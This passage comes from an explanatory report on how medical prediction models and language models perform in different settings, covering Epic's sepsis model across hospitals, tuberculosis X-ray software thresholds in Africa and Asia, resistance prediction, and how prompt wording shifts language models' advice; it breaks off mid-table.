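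|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model's AUROC was below Epic's range at all nine hospitals, and at the two with the most sepsis it was barely better than chance. Higher prevalence does not by itself lower the AUROC, so the explanation must be the kinds of patient these hospitals treat. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. Nine hospitals are too few to be sure, and the model did much worse at Hospital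 H than that hospital's sepsis rate would suggest.

### Alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

The nursing complaints that led Michigan to switch off its alerts in April 2020 were part of a wider pattern. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts across four health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of hospital patients fell by 35%.

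Part of the rise in the percentage came from a fall in the number of patients. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer counted. If only patients without alerts had dropped out, the original 953 alerts would have made up 14% of the smaller total. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from additional alerts.

The study did not measure whether those alerts were correct. Many of the patients were very ill, so the model may have been right that they were in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct warning could have prompted the wrong treatment. The effect also differed between hospitals. Most large ones had a higher share of patients with alerts, while the smaller ones varied more.

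### The second version

In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran the first version and the locally tuned second version on the same patients at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second, which was better at every site. The first version's best result was slightly above the top of the range Epic had advertised, so Epic's figures were attainable at some hospitals.

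| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alerts per 100 patients without sepsis | 17 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

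Local tuning did not remove the differences. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay. Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres with more complicated patients and longer stays. The hospital where the model performs best also depends on the measure. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, has the highest AUROC, but sepsis is much rarer there than at Oregon, so its alerts are correct less often.

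These figures exclude patients who became septic in the first hour and had no complete blood count available, because the second version can't give a reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all septic patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory, instead of 60% at both. How quickly a hospital's laboratory processes blood therefore affects how many cases the model can catch.

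The second version improved most clearly in timing. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. False alerts remain the main problem. To find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

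### The same scores, counted differently

Two other evaluations of the second version show how much its accuracy depends on the method of counting. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals that had not tuned the model. They first used the common method of assigning one score to each hospitalisation, which was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86.

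They then tested how well the highest score from the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight, for every hour of every stay. This is closer to the question a nurse faces at the bedside. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%.

The first method makes the model look better partly because it ignores false alerts that septic patients set off long before they became septic. Another reason is that half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alert. The second method's weakness is that its results depend on the length of the time windows. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, but they used a 12-hour window and combined the hours differently, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. A hospital that compares two published figures therefore needs to check that the researchers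 counted in the same way.

Measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* covers 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024, when clinicians did not see the scores. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 under the 2016 international definition and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

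### Easier and harder patients

Accuracy also varies between groups of patients. At the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, the difference between age groups was large.

| Age | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

With one threshold for everyone, the model missed about two in three septic patients under 34 and raised a false alert for about one in three non-septic patients over 69. A lower threshold for younger patients would catch more cases but also raise more false alerts. Changing the threshold for older patients would not make the model rank them as accurately as it ranks younger patients.

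The AUROC was the same for men and women. It was 0.89 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients, and the Mass General Brigham data show a similar difference (0.92 and 0.88). In both places sepsis was less common among Black patients, which fits the general pattern of better results where sepsis is rarer. These figures do not prove that the model treats the groups fairly, because all these studies count a patient as septic only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group, the missed cases count as patients without sepsis, and the model is scored as correct when it misses them too.

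A model's AUROC can be lower in one group because the patients are harder to tell apart, even if nothing is wrong with the model. In the Mass General Brigham data, the AUROC was 0.89 across all patients but only 0.75 among those admitted through the emergency department. The difference comes from which septic and non-septic patients are paired to calculate the AUROC. About 70% of the patients without sepsis went home from the emergency department, and about 74% of those with sepsis were admitted through it. Roughly half of all the pairs therefore match a septic patient ill enough to be admitted with a non-septic patient well enough to go home, and most models would rank such a pair correctly. Limiting the calculation to admitted patients removes these easier pairs.

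The same effect appears at triage, where nurses sort arrivals by urgency. The AUROC was 0.95 for the less urgent patients and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. The AUROC will be lower at a hospital with many very ill patients than at one whose emergency department treats mostly minor complaints, even if the model works equally well at both on any given type of patient. Researchers need to compare similar patients at the two sites to find out whether a model has got worse at a new one. But false alerts are the same burden for staff on a ward full of very ill patients, whatever the cause.

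### Poor ranking and wrong probabilities

Hospitals can fix poor calibration more easily than poor discrimination, and the results for the second Epic model show signs of both. Michigan and Emory need very different thresholds to catch 60% of cases. Each can choose its own threshold or convert the scores into probabilities that match its own records, but neither step changes the AUROC.

When both hospitals set their thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan has 17 false alerts per 100 patients without sepsis and Emory has 6. Recalibration can't close that gap, because the gap comes from how well the model ranks each hospital's patients. Michigan would need a model with better inputs or a better fit to its patients, and even that might not be enough if its patients are harder to tell apart.

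Another of Epic's models, which predicts death within a year, had different sensitivity and specificity in two patient groups at the same threshold. Patel and colleagues compare two studies that both used a threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer, the model flagged 63% of those who died, with a specificity of 70%. Among people aged 65 or older in general, it flagged 23% of those who died, with a specificity of 98%. The AUROCs were closer, at 0.73 and 0.82 respectively.

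Published studies make it hard to tell how common poor calibration is. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's models and found that most did not report calibration. In the Mass General Brigham study, which did, predicted and observed risks differed by about 5 percentage points on average under the sepsis definition the hospitals had used to train the model. That is a large error when only 2.9% of patients have sepsis, although the scores were never meant to be read as probabilities.

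Imaging systems can fail in the same two ways, and a count of missed cases doesn't show which. *Shift Happens*, by Halamka and Cerrato, describes a vendor's stroke detector that found only one of ten known strokes in CT scans from the Mayo Clinic. The clinic uses about a quarter of the usual radiation dose, which makes its images noisier than those the system was trained on. If the system still gave stroke patients higher scores than other patients, lowering the threshold for flagging a stroke would have helped it find more of them. If the noise had hidden the strokes completely, the system would have needed training on low-dose scans. The test included only patients with strokes, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities, and ten patients are too few for a reliable estimate.

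### Schizophrenia trials

The Epic studies compare hospitals that differ in many ways at once. Clinical trials are more uniform, because they follow written protocols and measure the same outcomes. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. One trial enrolled people in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. The researchers used 217 pieces of information on each of 1,513 patients from the start of treatment, such as symptoms, past admissions and blood tests, to predict who would be in remission after four weeks.

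Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.5 is chance.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after building on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

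Chekroud and colleagues conclude that such models depend heavily on context, but their results seem to support a more limited conclusion. Two thirds of the fall in accuracy, from 0.72 to 0.60, occurred within the same trial. This was due to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned random details of the patients used to build it. Moving to another trial lowered accuracy by a further 0.06. The models were never very accurate, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

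The researchers give three possible reasons why the models didn't transfer between trials. The patients may differ too much, although a model built on one trial didn't consistently predict outcomes even in the most similar trials. The trials may have left out information that matters, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on features of the trial itself, such as how it recruited patients. A model can't learn the effect of such a feature from one trial, because the feature is the same for every patient in that trial. Building a model on four trials at once should have helped, but it didn't, perhaps because four examples are too few.

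A later study of the same illness shows that predictions of this kind can transfer between patient groups, despite the failure in the five trials. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) describes models built on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Within their own group, the models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69%. In the other group they reached 64% to 66%, and a version with eight or nine inputs did about as well. These models predicted the outcome after three months instead of four weeks, which may have made it less subject to short-term fluctuations.

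### Models that transferred well

Some models keep most of their accuracy with new hospitals or patient groups. Epic's Deterioration Index predicts which patients on ordinary wards will need intensive care or die. Patel and colleagues combined seven studies of the index, covering 542,983 encounters, and found an average AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. At Michigan, its AUROC was 0.80 both for patients with COVID-19 and for those without. But the results ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one network, so a particular hospital may not match the average.

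Epic's model for predicting readmission had an AUROC of 0.73 in the company's own test, between 0.72 and 0.76 at three hospitals in North Carolina, and 0.69 in Lucerne, Switzerland. Among 467 patients receiving antibiotics through a drip at home, its AUROC was only 0.51. Accuracy fell far more in this narrower group of patients than in another country. SepsisWatch, a competing sepsis model, also remained accurate in an outside test at four emergency departments in Ohio, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.96.

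The accuracy of learned models may vary less than that of the fixed-rule scores they replace. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compares nine services within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables were statistically associated with sepsis, but in intensive care only 38% were. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services. Small services produce fewer significant results because they have fewer patients, so these percentages somewhat exaggerate the differences. Fixed-rule scores were less accurate in services where their components were less informative. The learned models' accuracy varied less, presumably because they could draw on other variables.

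A low AUROC also doesn't show whether a system helps patients. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* mentions another study in which Epic's sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, without increasing harmful interventions. Alerts that are often wrong can still be useful if they are quick to check and staff act on the correct ones.

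### Changes over the years

The effect of time is harder to measure, because testing a model years later at a new hospital changes both the time and the place. The first Epic model was trained on data from patients treated between 2013 and 2015, and Michigan tested it on patients from 2018 and 2019. Patel and colleagues list drift, overfitting and differences between patients as possible reasons why Epic's models fell short of the company's figures, but the studies they reviewed can't separate these causes.

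Following one model at one site avoids this problem. At Mass General Brigham, the weekly AUROC of the second version showed no drift between March and August 2024, but that period is too short to reveal slow changes.

The first version's coefficients never changed, so its accuracy can be roughly compared over a longer period. Its AUROC at Michigan was 0.63 in 2018 and 2019. Wong and colleagues ran it in the background at four health systems, including Michigan, between 2023 and 2025, and the lowest AUROC was 0.65. The model therefore apparently ranked Michigan patients no worse a decade after its training data was collected, though the two studies defined sepsis differently and excluded different patients.

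That stability applies only to discrimination. Calibration can worsen while the ranking of patients stays the same, and a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would not notice. The cardiovascular model's calibration apparently worsened in this way when more people took statins.

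## What happens where the common diseases are different?

The hospitals compared so far treated broadly similar diseases. Common diseases differ between regions, which can change both the most likely diagnosis and the threshold for further testing. A shadow on the lung that makes a doctor in one country think of cancer may suggest tuberculosis in another. Where tuberculosis is common, even a faint shadow may justify a test that would be wasteful elsewhere.

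Tuberculosis is a good case to study because many countries screen for it with the same few software products. The disease is curable, but health services missed about 3.1 million of the estimated 10.6 million new cases in 2022 (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, 2024). One reason is that the worst-affected countries have few radiologists. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended software for reading screening X-rays since 2021. It approved six products in June 2025 (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025).

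The software looks for abnormalities typical of tuberculosis and gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. If the score is above the threshold, staff ask the person for a sputum sample and run a molecular test, usually Xpert.

The score is not a probability. In a Ugandan screening programme, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) found that only 2.5% of people with scores around 0.5 tested positive (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*).

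### The same score in different places

Qin and colleagues ran 12 products on X-rays from 774 people in South Africa's national tuberculosis survey, a third of whom had the disease. Nine products had an AUROC above 0.84, and the best reached 0.90. But the thresholds needed to catch 90% of cases differed widely, even between the two best products (0.07 for Lunit and 0.48 for Nexus).

Thresholds did not transfer between populations either. In an earlier evaluation, version 7 of the product CAD4TB caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 50 out of 100. In South Africa, the same version caught 64% at that threshold, and it needed a threshold of 3 to catch 90%. Another evaluation tested mostly people over 55, almost none of whom had HIV. The thresholds that caught over 95% of cases there would have caught 83% in South Africa with qXR, 76% with InferRead and 66% with CAD4TB.

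WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds*, gives several reasons for such differences. People who go to a clinic because they feel ill tend to have more advanced disease than people found by screening, and therefore clearer signs on the X-ray. In the South African sample, 57% of those with tuberculosis reported no symptoms. HIV changes how tuberculosis looks, and other lung conditions can resemble it. Prevalence also varies, from under 5% in community screening to 10–20% among patients in clinics, which changes what share of alerts are correct.

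The results for qXR at its default threshold of 0.5 show how much the patients matter.

| People tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, no previous tuberculosis | 77% | 87% |
| South Africa, previous tuberculosis | 87% | 37% |
| Uganda, community screening | 79% | 95% |
| Mozambique, advanced HIV | 50% | 92% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the studies used different versions of qXR and confirmed the disease in different ways. The South African sample also left out people with a clear X-ray and no symptoms, who are the easiest to classify correctly. This omission probably explains part of Uganda's higher specificity.

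The difference between the first two rows comes from a single study. Healed tuberculosis leaves scars that can look like active disease, and the software flagged nearly two in three people who had recovered from it. Setting a separate threshold for this group helps little, because when each group's threshold is set to catch 90% of its cases, specificity is 33% for people with previous tuberculosis and 66% for the rest. As with the sepsis model at Michigan, the problem is that the software ranks these people poorly. Qin and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more people survive tuberculosis and live longer.

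### When HIV hides the disease

The Mozambican figures come from a clinic in Maputo for people with advanced HIV. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) compared the software's scores with the diagnoses doctors recorded for 238 patients. Doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 116 of them, and the software had flagged only 58 of those. Tuberculosis in people with advanced HIV often doesn't form the lung cavities that make it easy to see, and their X-rays can look entirely normal.

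The figures reported by Ruano Camps and colleagues indicate that a lower threshold, which they suggest testing, would not be enough. The software rated the X-rays of 43 of the 58 missed patients as normal. Flagging every X-ray with any abnormality would have raised sensitivity to only 63% and lowered specificity to 82%.

These figures may understate the software's performance. Only about one in five of the diagnoses had laboratory confirmation, so some of the "missed" patients may not have had tuberculosis. The broader evidence on HIV is mixed. In South Africa, most products had a lower AUROC for people with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant. *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV* cites a study by Tavaziva and colleagues in which two products were about 13 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV, while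 a third showed no clear drop.

A positive result was still informative in Maputo, where 85% of flagged patients had a tuberculosis diagnosis. In Uganda, only 24% of people with scores of 0.9 or more tested positive for tuberculosis. Part of the gap is due to prevalence: half of the Maputo patients had tuberculosis, compared with under 1% of the Ugandans. Most of the rest may be due to the stricter Ugandan standard, which counted only people with positive sputum tests as cases.

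### One score, four levels of risk

The meaning of a score also varies within one programme. Sung and colleagues used data from 52,835 people the Ugandan programme had screened near health centres, markets and transport hubs. For each group, they estimated the score at which 1% or 2% of people would test positive.

| Group | Score for a 1% risk | Score for a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15 to 39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
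| Men aged 40 or over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15 to 39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 or over | 0.44 | 0.89 |

A score of 0.6 therefore means a risk above 2% for a man of 50 and below 2% for a woman of the same age. Tuberculosis was four times as common in men as in women. It was about equally common in older and younger people, but older people were nearly three times as likely to have an abnormal X-ray, so an abnormal X-ray was weaker evidence of tuberculosis in them.

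Separate thresholds for the four groups raised sensitivity only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, at the same specificity. Lowering the threshold for everyone from 0.5 to 0.1 raised sensitivity much more, from 79% to 90%, but tripled the number of false alerts. The programme did not test people who scored below 0.1, so to estimate these sensitivities, Sung and colleagues assumed that one in 1,000 of them would have tested positive. If the true figure were three in 1,000, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 would be 66% rather than 79%.

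### How a programme sets its own threshold

WHO's toolkit describes how to choose a threshold from local data. The programme first decides where and for whom it will use the software, because a city hospital and a rural screening campaign may need separate studies. It then recruits people from that population and gives everyone both an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever score the software gives the X-ray. Testing the sputum of low scorers allows the programme to count the cases the software misses. An online tool then shows the sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and testing costs at each possible threshold, and the programme chooses one.

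The number of people needed depends on the expected sensitivity and the prevalence. WHO's figures follow from the standard formula for estimating a proportion to within 5 percentage points:

cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / 0.05²

If the programme expects a sensitivity of 90%, it needs 138 people with tuberculosis. At a prevalence of 2%, it has to recruit 6,900 people (138 / 0.02) to find them. Setting a separate threshold for people with HIV requires enough tuberculosis cases in that group as well.

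A cheaper option is to use stored X-rays from patients with a known diagnosis, which cuts the total to 276 people, half with tuberculosis and half without. But the stored cases may come from patients who were ill enough to seek care. Their scores would tend to be high, and a threshold chosen on them could miss the milder cases that screening is meant to find.

WHO illustrates the final choice with a fictional prison system where 3% of inmates have tuberculosis and each sputum test costs $20. Per 100,000 inmates, a threshold of 10 out of 100 misses 14 of 3,000 cases but sends nearly 92,000 people for testing, at a cost of $1.8 million. A threshold of 99 costs about $63,000 but misses 93% of cases. The tool can calculate the cost of the tests, but someone still has to judge how much a missed case matters.

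Many programmes skip this work. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* reports that early users chose thresholds in "diverse and unstructured" ways. Mozambique's national programme used the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 until it could calibrate locally. The Stop TB Partnership lists four strategies, from "set and forget" to the full WHO study, and warns that a new version of a product may need a new threshold. WHO advises programmes to keep monitoring results after the first calibration.

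The problem goes beyond tuberculosis. Lunde (2026) reviewed 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States and noted that US clearance often enables sales worldwide, including in poorer countries where nobody has validated the device locally.

### Antibiotics and local resistance

The right antibiotic can depend on the region. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 72 hours to identify a bacterium and test which drugs work against it, and a patient with a severe infection can't wait that long. Doctors therefore start with a drug that usually works locally. Many hospitals publish an antibiogram, a summary of how often recent bacterial samples were susceptible to each drug.

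*Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* (Frandeș, Azamfirei and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that estimate the chance of resistance for an individual patient. Typical inputs are earlier infections, recent antibiotics, catheters and length of hospital stay.

Suppose 5% of infections resist a drug at one hospital and 20% at another, and that a particular medical history doubles the odds of resistance at both. A patient with that history then has about a 10% risk of a resistant infection at the first hospital and 33% at the second. A model moved from the first hospital to the second without adjustment would still estimate 10%, and might recommend a drug that fails in one in three of these patients.

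Adjusting for the local resistance rate would correct this error if the patient's history is equally informative at both hospitals, but it may not be. If resistance at one hospital depends mostly on a patient's earlier antibiotics, while at the other a resistant strain is spreading between patients in intensive care, the two hospitals need different predictors. Including the antibiogram as an input helps, but Frandeș and colleagues point out that antibiograms are retrospective and can miss recent changes. The system's advice also affects later resistance, because wider use of broad-spectrum antibiotics favours resistant bacteria.

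Published results are promising for the hospitals they came from. One model predicted resistance to carbapenems, a class of powerful antibiotics, in the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with an AUROC of 0.94. In a study of bloodstream infections, following the model could have raised the share of patients given an effective penicillin-like antibiotic from 70% to 79%. But most studies use past records from a single hospital, so there is little evidence on how often a model would choose the wrong drug when used elsewhere.

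### Language models and tropical diseases

A language model faces the same problem, although it has no local threshold to adjust. Most of its medical training text comes from richer countries, where many tropical diseases are rare. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) tested how much it helps to give the model more information about the patient. The researchers used 52 invented cases from the TRINDs dataset, each describing general symptoms, disease-specific symptoms, age and gender, location, and risk factors such as lifestyle. They removed or changed parts of the description and asked the model for the most likely disease, five times per question.

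These are the results for Gemini Ultra, a general model from Google.

| Information in the question | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Full description | 61.5% |
| All symptoms, but nothing else | 46.8% |
| All symptoms, age and gender | 44.9% |
| Everything except the specific symptoms | 44.5% |
| Full description, in French | 46.0% |

Location and risk factors helped considerably, but age and gender did not, and the best combination was symptoms, location and risk factors alone. Changing the patient's stated race or gender made no statistically significant difference. The drop in performance in French is worrying because French is an official language in many of the African countries where these diseases occur. MedLM, a model specialised for medicine, scored 47.9% on the full English description, which was lower than Gemini's score.

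In another test, the researchers changed every patient's location to San Francisco. Accuracy fell, though least when the question also gave the full symptoms and risk factors. Part of this drop is sensible, because a doctor should think a tropical disease less likely in San Francisco unless the patient has recently travelled or has some other risk factor. Asiedu and colleagues treat the drop as a loss of performance, but their test still counted the original disease as the only right answer, so it can't separate a reasonable change in diagnosis from an error.

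Gemini also did significantly better on new versions of the cases when its instructions included all the original cases and their answers as examples. The new versions described the same diseases, so this does not show that the model would do better on diseases missing from the examples.

*AfriMed-QA* (2024) contains 15,000 questions on ordinary medicine as well as tropical disease, drawn from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The performance of the 30 language models tested varied significantly by specialty and country, and was clearly worse on its multiple-choice questions than on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Models specialised for medicine again did worse than general ones. Models small enough to run on local devices struggled to pass, which matters for clinics with poor internet connections. Much stronger models have appeared since both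 studies, so their scores are a poor guide to how large these gaps are now.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a tool called AI Consult to test whether a language model helps patients, which exam questions can't show. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult checks the notes as the officer types them and raises a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines and take local conditions into account.

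The first results came from a study of nearly 40,000 visits, published by OpenAI and Penda. The tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reports that these gains depended on fitting the tool into clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it.

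Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and for 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit for patients, though it did not rule out a modest one.

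The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. In the trial, experts also rated the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when the officers had the tool. But about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so better decisions could have improved that measure only slightly. Individual patients may still benefit. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a baby who turned out to have a heart defect.

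Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in just 4.2% of them, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. Habits seemed hard to change, since 76% of patients with a high fever received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone with access to the tool had the version adapted to Kenya, so the trial does not show how much that adaptation helped. Penda's clinics also have regular audits and fairly high standards, so the results may differ in rural or public clinics.

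### Outbreaks and shortages

The trial lasted 12 weeks, too short to test the tool across a full year of seasonal diseases. A locally calibrated system can become inaccurate when the season changes or an outbreak begins, and the figures needed to correct it may be misleading then. In the Philippines, reported tuberculosis cases fell by 37% between 2019 and 2020 because lockdowns kept people away from clinics and health workers had moved to other duties, not because the disease had become rarer. A programme that estimated prevalence from these reports would have lowered everyone's estimated risk just as more cases were going undetected.

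Local resources are part of the context too. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Advice to see a specialist may be medically right but impossible to follow. The clinic in Maputo was the city's only primary-level outpatient facility with both a digital X-ray machine and the software, and even there half of the new patients did not get a score.

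In Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, laboratory capacity helped determine the threshold at which software referred people for TB testing. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile screening project that X-rayed up to 87 people a day, while the laboratory could test about 30. The team first ran the software on 641 old X-rays and found that a threshold of 27 would refer 35% of people, the same share as the radiologists had referred. The team started at 25 to miss fewer cases. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, more than the laboratory could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, after reviewing the results and consulting staff, it raised the threshold to 32.

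This method is much cheaper than WHO's full study, but it can't show how many cases the software misses. The project found tuberculosis in 4.9% of the people it screened with the threshold at 28 and in 4.2% at 32. The drop may be partly due to cases missed at the higher threshold, or tuberculosis may have been less common among the people screened later. The team also bought two more testing machines and hired technicians, which let it test more of the people the software flagged.

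## How does context change the advice of language models?

A language model's advice depends on all the text it receives, called the prompt. The model has no threshold like the one a tuberculosis programme can raise in its software when the laboratory is full. The prompt usually contains the patient's details and the user's question. It may also contain instructions that the vendor or hospital wrote in advance, documents the software has looked up, and earlier messages in the conversation.

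The model splits all this text into short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Clinical facts enter the same calculation as the rest of the text, so a potassium level, a spelling mistake or an advertisement can each change the advice.

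Because the model chooses each token at random according to its probability, the same prompt can produce different advice. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the answers vary. If a token's original probability is p, its new probability is proportional to p^(1/T). For example, if the next token decides between a clinic visit, at 80%, and staying at home, at 20%, then T = 0.7 changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%, so about one patient in eight gets the less likely advice. With T = 0, the software always picks the more likely option. This makes the advice more repeatable but hides how close the decision was. The user sees the same advice whether its probability was 51% or 99%, although a small change in wording could reverse the 51% choice.

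### How good the models are

Language models now diagnose very well from written information. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians each suggested diagnoses at three stages of the patient's visit, using the text in the record. Two other physicians scored the suggestions without knowing their source. The table shows how often the suggestions included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

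| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

OpenAI's o1 and both physicians improved as they got more information, which is the context sensitivity a hospital wants. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. But the physicians worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing the patient. Emergency doctors also often need to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient before they know the exact diagnosis. The study is small, and OpenAI has since replaced o1 with newer models.

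A 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* tested three of these newer general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, against two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*). Gemini answered 97.4% of US medical licensing questions correctly, while the specialised tools scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The gap was wider on open-ended medical conversations. GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while OpenEvidence scored 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3% (EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*). The comparison is controversial, and the journalist Simon Spichak points out that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

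High average scores also don't show whether a patient would have got the same advice after describing the same symptoms differently.

### Wording, tone and typing errors

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message* with 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each text in nine ways meant to leave the clinical facts intact, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or dramatic language. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the original and altered versions. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

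A study like this has to separate the effect of the wording from random variation. If a model advises a visit 90% of the time, two answers to the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A researcher who asked once before and once after a change could report an 18% effect of wording when there was none. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore asked the models about the unchanged texts again and subtracted the disagreement they found. The figures below, for advice on managing at home, are percentage points above that baseline.

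| Change to the text | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
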